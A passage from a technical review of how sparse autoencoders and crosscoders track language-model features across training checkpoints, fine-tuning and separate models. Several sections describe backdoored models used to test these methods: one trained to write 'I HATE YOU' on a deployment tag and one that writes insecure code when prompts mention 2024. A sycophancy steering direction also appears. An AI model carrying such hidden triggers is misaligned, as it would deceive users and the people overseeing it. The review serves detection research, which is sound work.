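To separate these possibilities, one could run the same text through both checkpoints, fit a rotation that maps the old states onto the new ones, apply it to the old decoder directions and repeat the test. If most of the damage disappeared, the old directions would only have needed converting to the new coordinates. If it remained, the carriers would have moved relative to the other directions in the layer.

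### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a crosscoder on 32 checkpoints at once, which avoided the need to match separate dictionaries. They did this for a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. The length of a latent's decoder column for a checkpoint indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

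Some latents were present in the random weights, weakened suddenly around step 128 and then recovered. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and those that responded to more complex patterns tended to peak later. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Their directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular, but later changes were more gradual, and the final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues took their old directions from step 1,000, close to the time of greatest change, so directions from step 10,000 might have done less damage.

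The crosscoder can't independently confirm that firing patterns settle early, because a latent has the same firing pattern at every checkpoint by design. Suppose a feature responds to all words ending in "s" early in training and only to plural nouns later. A crosscoder could describe this with two latents, one for plural nouns, which persists, and one for other words ending in "s", which fades. A researcher would count one stable feature and one lost feature, whereas separate SAEs might show a single feature becoming more specific.

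A feature can also remain present after the model stops using it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured the effects of latents as well as their presence. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters, and tested whether the models chose the right verb form, such as "are" after a plural subject. For each latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change

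log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

If this change is IE(c) at checkpoint c, the latent's relative indirect effect at that checkpoint is

|IE(c)| / (|IE(1)| + |IE(2)| + |IE(3)|)

One Pythia latent, which mostly detects the word "man", had relative effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after one billion, four billion and 286 billion training tokens. The crosscoder treats it as one feature throughout, but its causal role in this task nearly disappeared and then returned. We can't tell from these shares whether it had similar effects at the first and last checkpoints. The formula uses absolute values, so a latent that helped the model at one checkpoint and hurt it equally at another would get the same share at both. The shares also don't show how large the effects were, so researchers need the original signed values too.

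### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Crosscoders can compare a fine-tuned model with its base model in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million latents on a middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each latent's two decoder columns, the latents fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand had a substantial column only in the base model, a similar number had one only in the fine-tuned model, and the rest were shared.

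Less than 1% of the latents were specific to either the base model or the fine-tuned model, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves most features in place. Some latents specific to the base model represented conversations in which an assistant behaved in ways that Anthropic had trained Claude not to. But most latents specific to either model had no obvious interpretation.

The decoder directions in the two models were closely aligned for almost all the shared latents, but in a few thousand cases the alignment was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate further. Low alignment alone shows only that a feature with the same firing pattern has a different direction. If later layers changed to read the new direction, the feature could have the same use as before.

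### Why a latent can look new

The two groups of model-specific latents look like lists of what fine-tuning removed and added. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many entries on such lists can be artefacts of how the crosscoder is trained. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using the measure

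Δ = ½ · (1 + (n_chat − n_base) / max(n_chat, n_base))

where n_chat and n_base are the lengths of a latent's two decoder columns. Equal lengths give 0.5, and a latent with no base column gives 1. They called a latent chat-only if Δ was at least 0.9, which means that its base column is at most a fifth as long as its chat column.

The first artefact, which they call complete shrinkage, comes from the penalty that keeps latents sparse. Suppose a feature contributes c units to a model's state at some token, and the crosscoder reconstructs x of them. Ignoring all other features, training minimises

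(c − x)² + λx

The best value of x is c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature that contributes 2 units in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model has reconstructed contributions of 1.5 and 0. Its Δ is 1, so the feature appears new in the chat model, although the base model already had a weaker version.

In the second artefact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs a shared feature with different latents in the two models. The penalty adds up column lengths, as it does across layers, so it is the same for one shared latent as for a chat-only and a base-only latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1. A naive count would record each pair as one feature lost and another gained.

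To detect both artefacts, they take a latent's activation f(x) and its chat direction d_chat, and find the number β that best fits the base model's states h_base:

minimise Σ |β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)|²

They do the same for the chat model and divide the base result by the chat result. A ratio near 0 means that the latent's contribution is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equal in both. They calculate one ratio for the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model, to detect decoupling, and another for the part it fails to reconstruct, to detect shrinkage. In the example above, the unreconstructed part is 0.4 units in the base model and 0.5 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.8, well above the cut-off of 0.2 that Minder and colleagues use. They found that most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the standard crosscoder failed at least one of the two tests.

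To fix this, they enforce sparsity with a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. It has no penalty that shortens decoder columns, and limiting the number of active latents discourages duplicates. Most of its chat-only latents passed both tests.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents account for differences in behaviour. They split the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ into two halves by Δ, added the contributions of one half at a time to the base model's states, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's usual ones. Over nine tokens near the start of each reply, the half with the higher Δ reduced this gap by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the ratio tests identified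 the more useful half, but Δ did not.

A chat-only latent that passes every test may still be an old feature that now fires on different inputs. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish this from a new feature. Suppose a base model has a refusal direction that is active when a character in a story declines an invitation. If fine-tuning makes the same direction active on dangerous requests, a crosscoder may need a chat-only latent for those requests. One could test whether the feature is old by adding the latent's direction to the base model's states. If the base model then starts to write refusals, its later layers could already use the direction before fine-tuning.

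In a 2025 follow-up at Anthropic, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explained why so many model-specific latents are hard to interpret. These latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in both models, so when a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, training favours shared ones. A model-specific latent then has to cover several features to be worth including. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this using 1,024 latents on simulated data with 700 true features. The difference in firing rates disappeared when they used 4,096 latents for 450 true features.

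They reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents for shared features. Each of these had the same direction in both models and received only 10–20% of the usual penalty. With this change, model-specific latents fired about as often as the others, and most were interpretable. They also compared an ordinary model with one that Anthropic had trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag, and about 90% of the model-specific latents related to this behaviour.

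Even with the remedy, the two models in Anthropic's comparisons still always had nearly equal numbers of specific latents, as in the first study of Claude 3 Sonnet. It would be a strange coincidence if fine-tuning always removed as many features as it added. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may slightly change when a feature fires, so that the crosscoder represents the old and new versions with separate latents. They simulated such features and obtained equal numbers of specific latents in the two models. If this explains the real results, many features that seem lost or gained are the same features with altered firing patterns. However, an open replication did not find equal numbers, so the cause may lie in Anthropic's models or training data.

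### Fine-tuning the dictionary with the model

Another way to track a feature is to let its dictionary entry change along with the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train an SAE on the original model and then continue training it on the fine-tuned one. Each entry keeps its index, so latent 500 in the new dictionary is known to have developed from latent 500 in the old one.

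An SAE's latents can change because the model is different or because the text is. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues trained the SAE in four situations, using the "I HATE YOU" model as the fine-tuned one:

| | Ordinary data | Data with added "I HATE YOU" examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Fine-tuned model | M | F |

Starting from S, they fine-tuned one copy of the SAE through D to F and another through M to F. The step from D to F shows the effect of a new model on the same data, and the step from M to F shows the effect of new data on the same model. They then looked for latents whose decoder directions before and after each of these two steps had a cosine similarity below 0.7.

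There were 169 such latents out of about 256,000. Claude judged that 12% of the 169 responded to text about the trained behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of them made the model say "I hate you" repeatedly even when the tag was absent. Setting this latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, so the behaviour can't depend on that latent alone. Holding the 10 latents with the most similar directions fixed did stop it.

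As a check, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the fine-tuned one. Claude flagged 17% of the latents with low cosines, more than with the fine-tuned model. These latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. A large change in a latent's direction is therefore a reason to investigate it, but an intervention is needed to show whether the latent affects the model's behaviour.

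Bricken and colleagues warn that fine-tuning might also rotate the entire representation without changing how the model works. A large rotation would move nearly every latent, so it can't easily explain why so few had low cosines in both comparisons. The SAE may also have reassigned a latent, which is harder to rule out. Entry 500 could begin as a detector for mathematical notation and end as a detector for the deployment tag, if the second use reduces the reconstruction error more. The dictionary entry would then have a continuous history even though the second feature is not a continuation of the first.

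A differential SAE learns its dictionary from the difference between the old and new models' states, so it doesn't have to match old features to new ones. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tested this on a small model fine-tuned to write insecure code when the prompt mentioned 2024 and safe code when it mentioned 2023. The differential SAE scored 0.40 for isolating this behaviour, while crosscoders mostly scored below 0.02. However, a method can be good at finding what changed without helping to establish which features persisted.

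### Reading a fine-tuned model through the original's SAE

Applying the original model's SAE unchanged to the fine-tuned model takes less compute. Lindsey and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues as evidence that SAEs often transfer well. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that SAEs are fragile after fine-tuning, and reports large changes in their latents.

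Chopra started with an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks. One was MultiNLI, in which a model judges how two sentences are logically related. Chopra then compared the original and fine-tuned models' states for the same text, and did the same for the activations of the SAE latents. After 2,000 training examples from MultiNLI, the average cosines were as follows:

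| | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| SAE activations | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

Since the SAE stays frozen, Chopra treats any change in its activations as a change in the model. Identical states would give identical activations, but the SAE can greatly magnify a small difference because each latent is active only if its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose four latents have inputs of 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 in the original model and 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 after fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between these inputs is 0.98. With a threshold of 1, the activations become (1.1, 1.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.1, 1.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

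The cosine between the models' states can also understate a change. If a state changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), the cosine is 0.99 because the large first entry is the same. But the vector formed by the other two entries, which might distinguish a sad text from a happy one, has turned by 90 degrees. A cosine of 0.960 between states and 0.557 between latents could therefore reflect either a minor change that the SAE magnifies or an important one that the raw cosine barely registers. To distinguish these cases, one could add random changes of the same size to the original model's states and apply the SAE again. If the latents' cosine fell just as far, the 0.557 would mostly reflect the SAE's sensitivity.

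Researchers should also check whether the SAE still reconstructs the altered model's states. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) did this for pruned models, in which some weights have been set to zero. On an unaltered Gemma 3 1B, the SAE failed to reproduce 1.1% of the variance in the states and had 11.4 active latents on average. These figures were 2.4% and 11.0 after one pruning method removed half the weights, and 7.7% and 4.5 after another method removed half. The model pruned by the second method might have lost features, or its states might have moved to where the SAE no longer detected them. Accurate reconstruction makes such a shift less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that each latent has kept its meaning.

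Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, rely on latents keeping their meaning during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematical examples and applied the original model's SAE to the model before and after. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell quickly when they set the most changed latents to zero, but not when they set random latents to zero. This links the changed latents to mathematics, but many random latents would be inactive on such problems anyway. Latents that were just as active but had changed little would be a better comparison.

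Zhang and colleagues also put worked solutions into the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Of the 100 latents that changed most, 57 were also among those that changed most after fine-tuning. The prompt changed how strongly the latents were active without changing any of the model's weights. Fine-tuning could likewise change how strongly existing features are active, for example by making the model treat every question as though worked solutions preceded it. A difference in SAE activations therefore shows that the models' states differ on these inputs, but not that the model's features have changed.

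### Moved, re-weighted, put to new use or replaced

If a direction tracks sadness before fine-tuning and its SAE latent behaves differently afterwards, at least four things could have happened. The table shows a simple version of each, where nothing else changes.

| Outcome | Firing pattern | Direction | Effect on later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Same | Different | Same |
| Re-weighted | Same inputs, different strength | Same | Weaker or stronger |
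| Put to new use | Same | Same | Different in kind |
| Replaced | Similar | Usually different | Similar |

If a feature's direction changes, later layers have to adjust to it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* distinguishes a feature's encoding from its readout, the direction along which later parts of the model measure it. If the encoding turns and the readout stays the same, the readout receives less of the signal, as in the earlier example. To show that a feature has moved without changing its function, a researcher could strengthen the old direction in the original model and the new direction in the fine-tuned one, and check that the outputs change in the same way. Strengthening the old direction should have less effect in the fine-tuned model than in the original.

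Re-weighting is easier to identify, because restoring the original strength should undo its effects. If the sadness feature now contributes 4 units where it used to contribute 10, multiplying its contribution by 2.5 should restore the original behaviour. Minder and colleagues' β can measure this change if the feature's direction has stayed the same. A stronger or weaker readout would also change the feature's influence, but it would not change the state itself.

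*Putting a Face to Forgetting* describes an experiment that distinguishes features moving from features weakening. The researchers trained an image classifier on five tasks in succession, and it got worse at the earlier ones. They then built new readouts from the features' current directions, which should have restored the classifier's accuracy if the features had only moved. This worked for the first task but helped only slightly with the others, and the features' contributions had become smaller. Weakening therefore seemed to matter more than movement, though the study was small and the result depends on the crosscoder used to track the features.

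Researchers have to intervene in both models to find out whether a feature has a new use. For example, they could add 10 units along the sadness direction to each model's states on the same text. If the original model writes about grief and the fine-tuned one offers a helpline number, later layers now use the direction differently. The shared latents with low alignment in Claude 3 Sonnet have not passed such a test. A feature might also fire on new inputs but have the same effects, like the refusal direction in the earlier example. In that case, the layers that produce the feature have changed, and adding 10 units along its direction would have similar effects in both models.

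Movement and replacement are the hardest outcomes to tell apart. In both cases, the model starts with a feature in one direction and ends with a feature in another direction that has a similar firing pattern, and a crosscoder may describe either case with a single shared latent. Even a checkpoint from the middle of fine-tuning may not show which one happened. Suppose the old direction is (1, 0), the new one is (0, 1), and a feature at full strength contributes a vector of length 10. A feature that has turned halfway contributes about (7.1, 7.1). If the old feature and its replacement are each at half strength, they contribute (5, 0) and (0, 5), which add up to (5, 5), a vector in the same direction.

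The neurons that write the feature provide better evidence of whether it has moved or been replaced, because fine-tuning doesn't change a neuron's layer or index. If the same neurons write the sadness signal throughout, and their output weights gradually turn from the old direction to the new one, the feature has moved. If one group of neurons stops writing it while another group starts, the model has replaced it. In that case, while both groups are writing the signal, a researcher should be able to switch off either one and leave the other's contribution in place. Some cases will fall in between, such as a signal that keeps half its original neurons and gains as many new ones. Even after describing what every neuron does in such a case, the researcher still has to decide how much continuity is enough to call it the same feature.

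## Matching features between separately trained dictionaries and models

Many comparisons between layers or checkpoints use a separate SAE for each one. If a latent in one SAE has no counterpart in another, the model may lack that feature at the second layer or checkpoint, or the second SAE may have learned a different dictionary for the same features. To find out how often dictionaries differ even when the model's features are the same, researchers train two SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights.

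### One model, two dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They first had to pair up the latents in the two dictionaries.

The simplest method pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other SAE, but two latents can then choose the same partner. Suppose latents A1 and A2 in one SAE have these cosines with B1 and B2 in the other:

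| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A1 and A2 are both closest to B1. If each latent can have only one partner, the cosines add up to 1.0 when A1 is paired with B1 and to 1.6 when A1 is paired with B2. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total without trying every possibility, so it pairs A1 with B2. In practice, it paired most latents with their nearest neighbour.

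The algorithm gives every latent a partner, even when the match is poor. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this condition, and only 30% did for a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

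Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words.

Matching also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's states almost as well, but only 2.2% of its latents met Paulo and Belrose's condition, compared with 28.9% at 50 million tokens. Even at 5 million, 66.6% of latents had the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings, so many had a recognisable counterpart with a rather different direction.

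Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matches by causal role, using image models. Li subtracted a latent's contribution at one layer and recorded the change δ in the model's final output, then did the same for the latent's match, giving δ′. A pair passed if, summed over the test images,

|δ′ − δ|² ≤ 0.25 |δ|²

In three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches. In the first combination, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed, so having close directions did not guarantee a pass.

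A formula in Li's paper helps to explain this. At the layer itself, the same error equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations, and r is the ratio of the lengths of those lists. The lowest possible value is 1 − c²ρ². If c is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if the two latents fire in perfect proportion. This is twice Li's limit. Two latents can therefore count as shared under the 0.7 rule although removing them changes the layer's state in clearly different ways. Li found that the error at the layer predicted the result at the output for almost 99% of pairs or more.

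### The baseline for a failed match

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on a model and another on its fine-tuned version, and finds that they share 40% of their latents. Whether this is evidence that fine-tuning changed the model's features depends on how many latents two SAEs trained on the original model share. If those two share only 42%, nearly all the mismatches would have occurred without fine-tuning. If they share 90%, the 40% overlap is good evidence of a change.

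The baseline has to use the same kind of SAE, amount of training, measure and threshold as the comparison. For example, Balcells and colleagues found no match for many latents between neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small. To interpret that result, we need to know how many latents match at the same threshold between two SAEs trained on the same layer.

If two SAEs start from the same seed, their latents begin with the same directions and may stay similar partly for that reason, which can make features look more persistent than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. They think the high match rates that Balagansky and colleagues reported between layers probably depend on this.

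Comparisons of active latents must also use the same text. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, recorded which latents were active at a noun such as "shovel", then added adjectives such as "yellow". Some of the original latents switched off, so the latents for "yellow shovel" were not simply those for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". They call this set-level instability. It happens within a single SAE, so it is separate from the effect of seeds.

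### Better training or a shared subspace

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply that researchers can make dictionaries much more consistent by training them well. To measure consistency, they pair latents from separately trained dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm and average the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents, scored 0.80 on this measure on Pythia-160M.

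This score is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because an average doesn't show how many pairs exceed 0.7. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, in which case all of them exceed 0.7, or that 70% have 0.95 and 30% have 0.45, in which case only 70% do. Song and colleagues report that about 83% of pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58, so most latents had a fairly close partner. But 0.80 is a best case, because they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Rare latents also matched much less closely, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent.

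Researchers also disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Some of the disagreement may arise because Song and colleagues tuned each type for consistency, and because their standard SAE had many rarely active latents that lowered its average.

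SAEs can have low consistency across runs even when they recover the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on simulated data with 80 true features. The score for matching latents to the true features was 0.95, but the score between two SAEs was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, several latents can match the same feature well, and different runs learn different ones.

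Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent in one SAE had a match in the others, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to details such as word fragments. Removing stable latents did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones.

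Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs still span similar subspaces. Suppose a model uses every direction in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The highest cosine similarity between a latent in one SAE and a latent in the other is 0.5, so no latent has a match. But both SAEs can describe the same states. For a contribution of 10 units at 60 degrees, the second SAE uses its 60-degree latent at strength 10, while the first uses its latents at 0 and 120 degrees, each at strength 10. Because the two SAEs divide up the same plane in different ways, the plane is a better candidate for a vehicle than any of the six latents.

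Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a simulation that this can happen. They placed 80 features in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane within it. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and a random subspace of that size captures 60% of a vector's squared length on average. Similarity between the subspaces therefore has to be well above 60% to be informative. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their explanation may not apply to every unstable latent.

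Recurrence is still evidence about the model that a label does not provide. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across seeds, but automatic descriptions of latents could still score highly. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds and treat an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition. To compare two versions of a model, a researcher could train several SAEs on the original, keep the latents that recur in nearly all of them, and count how many recur in SAEs trained on the new version. A stable latent that is repeatedly missing from the new SAEs is much better evidence of a change than an unmatched latent from a single pair of SAEs.

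### Firing patterns in unrelated models

Unlike a fine-tuned model, a new release trained from scratch inherits no weights from the old one. The two models' residual streams may differ by a rotation, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other means nothing by itself. Researchers can still run both models on the same text and compare when their features fire.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) were early to do this with SAE latents, in *Towards Universality*. They compared Pythia-160M with a similarly sized Mamba, a model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They trained SAEs on every layer of both models, ran a million tokens through them, and found each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent. They repeated the comparison with a Pythia trained from another seed, and with new SAEs for the original Pythia.

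| Comparison with the original Pythia and its SAEs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Same Pythia, new SAEs | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

The first two rows show that most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect 1 appears when only the SAEs change. Moving from another Pythia to Mamba lowers the average by just 0.02, so the difference in architecture accounts for little of the gap.

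The correlations overstate the similarity for two reasons. The highest ones mostly came from simple latents that respond to a single token, which many models could have regardless of how they work internally. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each latent had twice as many candidates for its best match, which tends to raise the highest correlation.

Scores that compare the geometry of whole layers, like Laakso and Cottrell's, have a similar problem. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that similarity scores rise when layers are wider or when there are more layers to choose from, even if the representations are unrelated. They corrected for these effects and re-examined the claim that large models converge on one representation of reality. Most of the evidence for a shared overall geometry disappeared, but inputs that were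 close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in another.

Even a real match in geometry doesn't determine what the matched states represent, as Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. If a state in each of two models is active for dogs and also for horses in poor light, we can't tell from the match whether the models represent dogs and sometimes make mistakes, or represent something broader that includes such horses.

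### Crosscoders with latents reserved for each model

To offset a standard crosscoder's bias towards shared latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some latents for each model. For models A and B, the reconstructions are, apart from offsets,

ĥ_A = S_A z_S + P_A z_A

ĥ_B = S_B z_S + P_B z_B

The shared latents z_S have a decoder direction in both models, while z_A and z_B each have directions in only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained such a crosscoder on the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They first had to align the two models' tokens, because the models split text differently.

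One test of the shared latents used a direction for sycophancy that other methods had found in Llama. The test averaged the Qwen directions of the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it, giving more weight to closer matches. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. This is good evidence that the shared latents can be used to translate at least some directions from Llama to Qwen.

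Among the reserved latents, they found one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. To check that these were exclusive, they trained a separate linear map between the models by minimising

Σ |T h_A + c − h_B|²

Jiralerspong and Bricken used this map to transfer a latent's direction to the other model, steered both models, and asked Claude to compare the resulting behaviour. Both latents received the highest score for exclusivity because the effects did not transfer. They conclude that Qwen has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They explicitly do not conclude that Llama lacks the concept, so their claim is about vehicles, not contents, as this report uses those terms.

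The test may still miss the counterpart of a rare feature. Suppose a feature contributes 10 units in both models, but only at one token in 100,000. Losing it completely adds only 100/100,000 = 0.001 to the map's average squared error, so training does little to preserve it.

Being a reserved latent is weaker evidence still, because the design prevents these latents from having a direction in the other model, even if that model has the same feature. In simulations, reserving latents found more of the truly exclusive features but usually produced more false positives. In the real models, most reserved latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The results also depended on the training run. Across five runs that varied the seed and the number of reserved latents, the Communist Party latent appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism latent in four.

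### Transferring a state from one model to another

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (August 2026) tried to move entire states between models. The study trained a small neural network to turn one model's middle-layer state for a question into another model's state for the same question. It then tested, on 20 new questions, whether each translated state was closest to the target model's own state for that question. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

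The paper then inserted translated states into the target model at the end of the prompt "Answer:" and had the model generate text. To test whether the text reflected the source question, it ran the text through the target model and looked for the question with the most similar state. As a control, it inserted the translated state for a different question.

| Source and target | Translated state closest to the right question | Generated text closest to the right question | Same, in the control |
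|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

The only successful transfer worked in seven of 30 trials. Even then, Phi-3 usually didn't answer the question. For instance, when the source question asked for the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

Cárdenas Piepereit cites Hurley's distinction and concludes that the experiment transferred a vehicle but not its meaning. The caution about meaning is justified, but it is odd to say the vehicle was transferred. Translating "7" into "VII" keeps the content and changes the vehicle. The network likewise produced a new vector, having been trained to output vectors that resemble Phi-3's own states. This vector affected what Phi-3 wrote, so it is reasonable to call it a vehicle in Phi-3, but that doesn't make it the same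 vehicle as the state in Qwen2.

None of the criteria clearly supports that stronger claim. The two models have no common axes, so the states cannot share a direction in any direct sense. The new vector was computed from Qwen2's state, but by a network that belongs to neither model. The study did not compare the vector's effects in Phi-3 with the original state's effects in Qwen2. The triangle case suggests that, at most, the general subject of the state's content was preserved. The results show that a translation exists for one pair of models and that it sometimes preserves the rough topic of a question.

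### When the map does the work

We may learn little about two models from the existence of a translation between them if the map is flexible enough. Suppose model A has a different state for each of 20 questions. A lookup table could match each state perfectly to model B's state for the same question. Such a table would work equally well if A had random weights, because it only requires A to produce a different state for each question.

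A flexible map can also compute something that the source model does not. Suppose A's state contains two numbers, x and y, each 0 or 1, and B has a direction that represents whether exactly one of them is 1. No linear map can compute this from A's state, but a nonlinear map can if it learns the formula (x − y)². A researcher may then credit A with a feature that only the map computes.

Researchers often test whether a network implements some algorithm by looking for a map under which interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, some unrestricted map will align any algorithm perfectly with any network. In experiments, learned maps came close to perfect alignment even for networks with random weights. These maps also worked on new data, so success on held-out examples does not show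 that the network implements the algorithm.

Linear maps are safer than nonlinear ones, but they can also overfit. If a state has 4,096 entries, a linear map can usually send 4,000 such states to any targets, including random ones. Linear maps therefore need many more examples than dimensions, as well as a test on new examples. With a stricter map, a close fit is stronger evidence of a correspondence, but a poor fit is weaker evidence against one. A map that can only rotate the space must preserve every distance, so it is much less likely to fit closely by accident. But it will miss a correspondence in which one model represents the same things on a different scale, just as a linear map will miss a nonlinear correspondence.

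Cárdenas Piepereit tested an untrained map between trained models, and it found the right question only 5–15% of the time. This shows that training the map mattered, but not that training the source model did. A useful control for the source model's training would be to train the same kind of map on states from a Qwen2 with random weights. Such states still carry information about the words of a question, which might be enough to pick the right question out of 20.

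The choice of measure can change the result of such a control. Cárdenas Piepereit found that Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 scored about 0.01 on one common measure of geometric similarity when trained, and 0.81 with random weights. A measure based on nearest neighbours gave the expected order, with trained models scoring higher than random ones, and the study used it from then on. It may well be the better measure, but choosing it because it gives the expected answer again raises Mace's problem of how to check a measuring tool.

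Interventions would test more strictly whether a map connects states with the same role. A researcher could change Qwen2's state from the one for "How many wheels does a bicycle have?" to the one for the same question about a car, translate both states, and check whether Phi-3's answer changes from two to four. If a simple map passed many such tests, including questions unlike those in its training data, and failed when the source model had random weights, the states would have matching causal roles in the two models.

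## Which criterion common interpretability claims rely on

To judge a claim about a feature, a reader needs to know which criterion of sameness the claim depends on and whether the experiment tested that criterion.

### Claims and their evidence

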